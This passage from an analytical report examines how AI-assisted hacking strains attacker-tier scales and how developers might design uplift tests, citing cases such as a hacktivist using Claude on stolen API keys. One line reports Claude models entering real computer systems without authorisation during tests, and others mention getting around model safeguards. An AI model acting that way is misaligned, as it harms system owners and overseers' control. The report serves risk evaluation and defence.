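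| A group linked to Russian espionage | Used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it | OC4 | OC4 |

The hacktivist is the clearest example of high capability with few resources. Working alone, this person used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and break into at least four sites. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to an AI model, so the keys' owners paid for the AI. A budget limit of $1,000 or $10,000 means little for an attacker who doesn't pay for the AI's work.

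The student group's zero-days cast doubt on one of RAND's scores. In 2024 RAND's experts gave OC2 operations at most a 20% chance of having zero-days available in large numbers, compared with 60–80% for OC4. The group's total of more than a dozen in a month looks closer to OC4. But Anthropic calls these flaws "possible" zero-days, and the group was not made up of beginners. One student had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

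CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the conclusion about merging tiers, but it relies on Anthropic's evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic also says it picked its most notable cases and that they aren't typical. These cases show that one person can now run a campaign of this size, but they don't show how many people can.

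The attacks were mostly familiar, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. States can use the same models as everyone else, so the tiers merge only if weaker attackers gain more than stronger ones, and evidence from four successful groups isn't enough to establish that.

The cases are better evidence that investigators can no longer recognise attackers by their methods. The Defense Science Board warned that a state might be behind a crude attack, and now a hacktivist may be behind a polished one, even without the kind of sponsor the Board expected proxies to have.

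### What one researcher achieved against HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

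For a small version of HAWK, the expected effort of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. That removed much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it.

This was research on a scheme nobody had deployed, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness before publishing. It is still a useful test of the scales because people once expected such results only from expert teams. One person working for 60 hours fits within RAND's limits for OC1, the lowest tier, but the $100,000 budget is ten times the limit for OC2 and would alone put the project at OC3.

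Experts had already done much of the work. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had studied attacks on HAWK, told Leiden University (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that the attack extends well-known tools rather than inventing fundamentally new mathematics. The result therefore shows that a model can complete a line of expert work for someone outside the field, but not that it can replace the whole field.

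Checking a model's work can also require more skill than starting it. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it. Most hackers can likewise run an exploit to see whether it works, so the difficulty of checking protects ordinary software less than it might seem.

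### What AI does not supply

The best reply to the merging argument is that the upper tiers never depended on hacking skill alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an AI company's insights, and 16 of them involve human intelligence operations or physical access, such as bribery, seduction, taking storage devices and armed break-ins. Amateurs can manage some of these, but planting an agent in a company or breaking into protected hardware takes people, preparation and often a government's protection, however good the attacker's AI model is.

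Infrastructure only partly separates the tiers. A lone attacker can rent servers or steal API keys, which was enough for the hacktivist, but a model can't give that person the secret access that a state gained to a telephone network ten years ago. RAND also expects the strongest states to have methods unknown to outside experts, because states have kept new kinds of attack secret for years or even decades.

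Attacks through suppliers are no longer a reliable sign of a top-tier attacker. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The Russian-linked group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Both attackers reached their victims through software and network services, which is still much easier than altering a chip during manufacture.

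A state also has people who can use what the hackers steal. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer-term work. A hacktivist who got into the same network could publish the data but probably wouldn't have analysts who could spend years studying it.

### Which parts of the scales survive

On the Defense Science Board's scale, the boundary between using known vulnerabilities and discovering new ones has weakened most. The hacktivist belongs in Tier III by technique, even though the flaw came out of work with Claude. The Board's policy relied on ordinary defences to stop Tiers I and II, and those defences will stop a smaller share of attackers if more of them can find new flaws. The top tiers have changed less, because they also require hardware tampering, spies and the ability to run many operations at once.

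RAND's levels still measure what an operation can do, but testers can no longer infer the level from the number of people involved. The limits on infrastructure, existing access and state support remain informative. The budget limits are less reliable because AI services differ widely in price and some attackers steal access to them. The rule that each level includes every capacity of the levels below also no longer holds. The hacktivist's agents may have done as much work as an OC3 team without giving the hacktivist that team's infrastructure.

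Scales that rate each factor separately, such as STIX and the Common Criteria formula, work better when AI does most of the attack. But an analyst who uses STIX must still decide whether an AI model counts as skill or as a resource.

None of the scales covers an attack without a human attacker. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents involved no hostile person or group to rank.

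AI can also make an attacker's tier temporary. The Defense Science Board could treat a group's abilities as fairly stable because they came from its members and its long investments. An attacker who depends on Claude may lose much of their ability when Anthropic bans the account, then regain it by stealing another API key. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer would keep that ability. Anyone who assigns a tier to an AI-assisted group therefore needs to record which model it used and whether someone else can cut off its access.

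## Should an assessment aim at uplift to one tier?

A developer usually has little time to test a model before release, and testing each tier requires different volunteers, tools and targets. Concentrating on one tier would save much of this work. The obvious candidates are beginners, because there are so many of them, and the most skilled attackers, because they can do the most harm. Testers could also cover several tiers, or ignore tiers and see whether the model can break into a well-defended system.

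### Each attacker's distance from harm

In CSIS's picture of ladders and gates, a gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. To use this picture, a tester needs to know how far an attacker already is from the gate and how much of that distance the model covers. The gate's height shows how hard the harm is to cause, which may have little to do with how bad it would be.

Suppose that extorting money from a hospital takes a working exploit, a way to move through the network unnoticed and a way to launder the ransom. Suppose also that a new model supplies only the exploit.

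| Attacker | Lacks without the model | Lacks with the model | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Exploit, quiet movement, laundering | Quiet movement, laundering | Closer, but still can't carry out the attack |
| Skilled crew without a programmer | Exploit | Nothing | Can now carry out the attack |
| Large crew with its own programmers | Nothing | Nothing | Saves time |

The model gives the beginner and the skilled crew the same help, but only the crew can use it to complete the attack. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would find uplift for the skilled crew and none for the other two.

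CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. To judge this, it wants testers to specify the harm, the attacker's existing resources and the bottleneck that the model weakens. It also wants them to record what people must still do themselves and whether the same capability would help defenders.

A ladder of tiers describes attackers only roughly, because it makes the capabilities they lack look interchangeable. An attacker who can't launder money gains nothing from a second exploit, so testers should list the missing capabilities instead of counting them.

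### The case for testing beginners

Aguirre and colleagues advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. Their advice reflects an old pattern in hacking. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security) notes that the number of potential attackers grew once people with little skill could use tools written by others, and argues that AI is now increasing that number dramatically. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar concern from Google's threat intelligence team.

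Starting with beginners also makes practical sense. Testers can recruit them easily, and safeguards probably work best against people who don't know how to get around a refusal or run a modified model themselves.

However, the answer for beginners is already clear for many simple attacks. Sperisen and colleagues found that an AI agent could complete every challenge in RAND's earlier trial with little guidance, so a developer would learn very little from repeating that trial with a stronger model. Results for beginners also understate what skilled attackers can do, since all AI systems perform better with skilled users, according to Schneier on Security.

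Beginners may also get a model's help without using it themselves. In 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around models' safeguards and sell AI-enabled hacking tools as a service. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. A trial that gives beginners a chatbot doesn't measure what they could do with a product a professional built from the same model. To estimate that, a tester would first have to find out what the professional could build.

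### The case for testing the most skilled

A state or a leading criminal group can cause more damage in one operation than thousands of petty frauds, yet few developers have thresholds that cover such attackers. These attackers could also do much more harm without becoming more skilled. *Offense at Scale*, an article by the AI testing company Irregular, describes "attacker scarcity": expert attackers are too few to pursue every possible target. A software company with 50 employees may be safe from them only because they have more valuable targets. If AI took over most of their work, they could attack the small company as well.

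The main objection is that the most skilled attackers gain less from any one model because they have alternatives. The NCSC expects some of them to adapt existing models or build their own to find and exploit vulnerabilities. A state can therefore gain a great deal from AI in general but almost nothing from a particular release. If a developer withheld that release, the state would lose only the difference between it and the next best option.

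This objection is weaker when one developer is well ahead of the rest. The best closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months on AISI's short hacking tasks. An intelligence service with early access to the closed models could use that lead to collect zero-days, some of which might remain useful for years.

Testing this tier is also difficult. A developer can use its own security experts as substitutes for intelligence officers, but these experts lack a state's existing access and secret methods.

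### Comparing the harm from two tiers

The four-factor formula from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* can show which tier's uplift would do more damage. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 10 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $50 million |
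| Annual damage without the model | $20 million | $500 million |
| Chance of success with the model | 3% | 22% |
| Annual damage with the model | $60 million | $550 million |
| Increase | $40 million | $50 million |

The model triples the low tier's chance of success and raises the high tier's by only a tenth, but the high tier's improvement adds more damage. The high tier's ten attackers make five attempts each a year, so an increase of two percentage points across those 50 attacks adds one success. If that one attack caused less than $40 million in damage, the low tier's improvement would add more.

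The order also depends on how many people the model attracts and how attackers use the time it saves. If it brought in about 1,700 more low-tier attackers (17%) as well as tripling the tier's success rate, the low tier's increase would also reach $50 million. But suppose each high-tier attacker used the time saved to attack 20 smaller companies a year, with a 50% chance of success and $1 million of damage each time. That would add another $100 million, more than either increase in the table.

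A hacking test can help estimate an attack's chance of success, but it reveals little about how many attackers there are or how much damage they do. SaferAI's human experts also disagreed much more about quantities like these than about probabilities. So a developer who chooses a tier by expected damage is relying mostly on figures that the test can't provide.

The low tier's improvement would also be easier to detect in a trial. A trial would need about 770 independent attempts with the model and 770 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the low tier's rise from 1% to 3%. It would need about 6,500 of each to have the same chance of detecting the high tier's rise from 20% to 22%. Nobody is likely to stage 13,000 expert attacks, so a trial based on success rates would probably miss the more damaging change. For skilled attackers, testers would do better to measure staff time, cost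 or the number of targets one team can handle.

### The case for testing several tiers

The gains in SaferAI's nine scenarios followed no steady pattern from lower to higher tiers, so a developer can't test one end of the scale and extrapolate to the other. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026, describes progress in frontier AI as changing the risk calculus for all organisations, which include the typical victims of every tier.

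A developer who tested only for uplift to beginners and states would also miss the attackers in between. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers a technically skilled attacker who wants money and is limited mainly by human labour. AI lets this attacker make far more attempts, so even a very low success rate can be profitable.

SaferAI estimates that a successful ransomware attack on a smaller company brings in $165,000 on average. If each attempt cost $85, the price of one of AISI's long test runs, the attacker would break even with one success in about 1,900 attempts. This ignores wages, laundering and the risk of arrest, but it shows why a model that usually fails could still be useful to a ransomware group. A trial that gave each volunteer only one target would not show this.

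Attackers can also use AI to move on to larger victims, which SaferAI calls "target uplift". SaferAI looked for this by pairing the same attacker tier with a small target and a large one. In its ransomware estimates, AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. In its infrastructure estimates, AI led more OC4 attackers to target large sites, especially once it could solve every benchmark task. To detect target uplift, testers therefore have to vary the target as well as the attacker.

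These combinations soon become too numerous to test individually. Zhang divides five attributes of an attacker into five levels each and a sixth into four, which allows 12,500 different profiles. However, Zhang lets testers specify a range, such as any attacker with up to a month available.

Trials of human uplift are even more limited. If RAND had divided its 157 participants among the eight groups that CSIS's comparison needs, each group would have had about 20 people. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size could be as large as ±31 percentage points. Covering more tiers with the same number of volunteers can therefore leave a developer knowing less about each tier.

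### The case for testing against a target instead

When an AI agent does most of the attack, who starts it may matter less than whether the agent succeeds. A tester can then choose a target and an outcome, such as copying a protected database, without specifying the attacker's tier. In one such test, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network without human help. It scored the models on actions verified in the network's logs and ignored their claims of success.

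Such a test can include defenders who respond, which Sperisen and colleagues consider necessary now that models do so well against passive targets. It can also match thresholds that specify an outcome, such as Meta's. But it is expensive, and the result depends on how skilled and alert the defenders are.

A tester also can't leave the attacker out completely. Limits on tokens, tools and attempts imply how rich, skilled and patient the attacker is, and a tester who starts the model inside the network assumes that the attacker already has access.

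The test doesn't measure uplift by itself either. A model might take over the network in a way any competent criminal already could, or fail overall but make one difficult phase much cheaper for a state. Testers can learn some of this by recording what people still have to do, as CSIS advises. If the model needs an expert once, to choose between two exploits, the result applies to attackers who have access to an expert. If the model needs no help, the result applies to anyone who can start the program and pay for it.

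A defended target is a good starting point for testing AI agents, because testers can see what help the agent needed and then work out which tiers could use it. Such a target is less suitable for models that mainly advise people, because the result then depends heavily on who takes the advice.

### When a test is worth running

A test is worth running when its result is uncertain and could change a decision about safeguards. Suppose a developer can restrict a model to approved customers, at a cost of $10 million in lost business. The model has probability q of giving attackers uplift. If it does, releasing it without the restriction would cause $40 million of damage, all of which the restriction would prevent.

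Without a test, the developer should take whichever option has the lower expected cost, $10 million for the restriction or $40 million × q for an open release. With a perfect test, the developer pays for the restriction only when it is needed, at an expected cost of $10 million × q. In millions of dollars, the value of the test is

value of test = min(10, 40q) − 10q

| Probability of uplift (q) | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
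|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| 25% | $10 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 95% | $10 million | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |

The test is worth most at 25%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either option. Errors in real tests matter more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose a test misses one in five cases of real uplift but never gives a false alarm. It is still worth $6 million at 25%, but it is worth nothing at 95%, because uplift would remain likely even after a negative result and the developer should restrict the model anyway.

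This reasoning favours different tests for different tiers. For a leading model, helping beginners with simple attacks is close to the 95% case, and helping an amateur plant a spy in a company is close to the 2% case. A developer would usually learn more from testing whether a small criminal group could now get through a well-monitored network.

The value of a test also depends on which safeguard the developer is considering. If a state could use an equally good model from elsewhere, restricting which customers get access would not stop it, so a test to decide on that restriction would be worthless for this tier. The same test might be valuable if the result might lead the developer to delay the release while software companies fixed the flaws the model had found.

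A test can change a safeguard only if somebody acts on the result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends clear, evidence-based, practical thresholds for when risk becomes intolerable. A developer who has not decided what result would trigger a restriction may find a reason to release the model whatever the test shows.

Regulators face a similar problem, because EU law requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks but also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest weighing the information a test provides against its burden on the developer. They describe an informative test as realistic, rigorous, closely tied to the risk and sensitive to changes in ability.

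They propose starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Their example concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. Failure is informative because the task is so much easier than a real attack, while success is only a weak sign of danger.
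- BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and covers a wider range of tasks, but it takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and gives statistically stronger results, at what appears to be the highest cost.

For a small new model, the first test may be enough. A developer who expects a leading model to pass that test could reasonably skip to a harder one.

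### From a tier to a test

After choosing a tier for which the result is uncertain and would matter, a developer should find that tier's bottleneck. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. The tester should test the bottleneck phase first and then the whole attack.

One of Zhang's profiles, for example, describes five criminals with rented servers, commercially available exploit tools, between $50,000 and $1 million, and up to a week for an operation. They know little about their particular targets. The profile doesn't give their chances of success, so those in the table are invented.

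| Phase | Without the model | With the model, each phase tested alone | With the model, in a complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Moving inside the network | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Extortion | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 4.8% | 14.4% | 9% |

Moving inside the network is the bottleneck because it has the most room for improvement. Perfect help there could multiply the group's overall success by five, while perfect help with extortion could raise it by only a quarter. If the group's main problem were expense rather than failure, the tester would look for the phase that cost the most.

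To test movement inside the network, the tester should start the model with access to a machine there. Otherwise the model might fail to get in, and the tester would learn nothing about that phase. Zhang also suggests supplying whatever the attacker would already know, so that the model doesn't lose marks on steps this attacker needs no help with.

Testers should match the effort they put into getting good results from the model to the attacker's skill. A basic user might try a few known tricks for getting past refusals, while an expert might retrain the model or build software around it. Human volunteers need time to get used to the test environment, or the tester will mistake their unfamiliarity for a lack of ability.

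The length of the test should suit the attacker's aim. Zhang cites figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them. In 2025 the median was 14 days, with about 42% of intrusions lasting a week or less and about 12% lasting more than six months. A week is therefore realistic for the criminal group but too short for spies who want to stay for a year.

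Testing one phase can't show how the model's actions in that phase affect the others. In the example, the model triples the chance of moving through the network, which would raise overall success to 14.4% if the other phases stayed the same. But in the complete attack, it moves so noisily that defenders often respond before the extortion begins, and overall success reaches only 9%. Testing one phase can also underestimate overall success, for instance if the model collects passwords in that phase that make a later one easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most tests still examine isolated skills rather than a full attack.

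The bottleneck may also have moved. With the model's help, the group now fails most often at getting in, so the tester should examine that phase next. A later model that helped only with that phase might have seemed harmless before, but it could now enable considerable damage.

### Why one tier's result can't clear a model for the others

In the hospital example, a trial with beginners would show no additional completed attacks. A trial with the large crew would also show none, because that crew could succeed without the model. After either trial, or even both, the developer might conclude that the model was safe, although it had given the skilled crew the one thing it lacked.

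Zero uplift can mean that the model gave no useful help, that the attacker still lacked something else, or that the attacker didn't need the help. Only the first reason would apply to every tier. A success rate alone can't show which reason is correct, but testers can tell the reasons apart by recording where each attempt stopped and how long each phase took.

Findings about what people can do with a model carry over from one tier to another more easily than findings about uplift. If experts with good tools and plenty of time can't make the model complete an attack, beginners with the same model almost certainly can't either. That result covers only beginners who attempt that attack by that method, and it holds only until somebody finds a better way to use the model. A state might still use the model for part of a more ambitious operation.

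If beginners can carry out an attack by typing a simple request, experts can type the same request. A developer who has seen beginners succeed doesn't need a second trial to learn whether experts could do it, but would still have to find out whether the model saves experts any time or lets them attack more targets.
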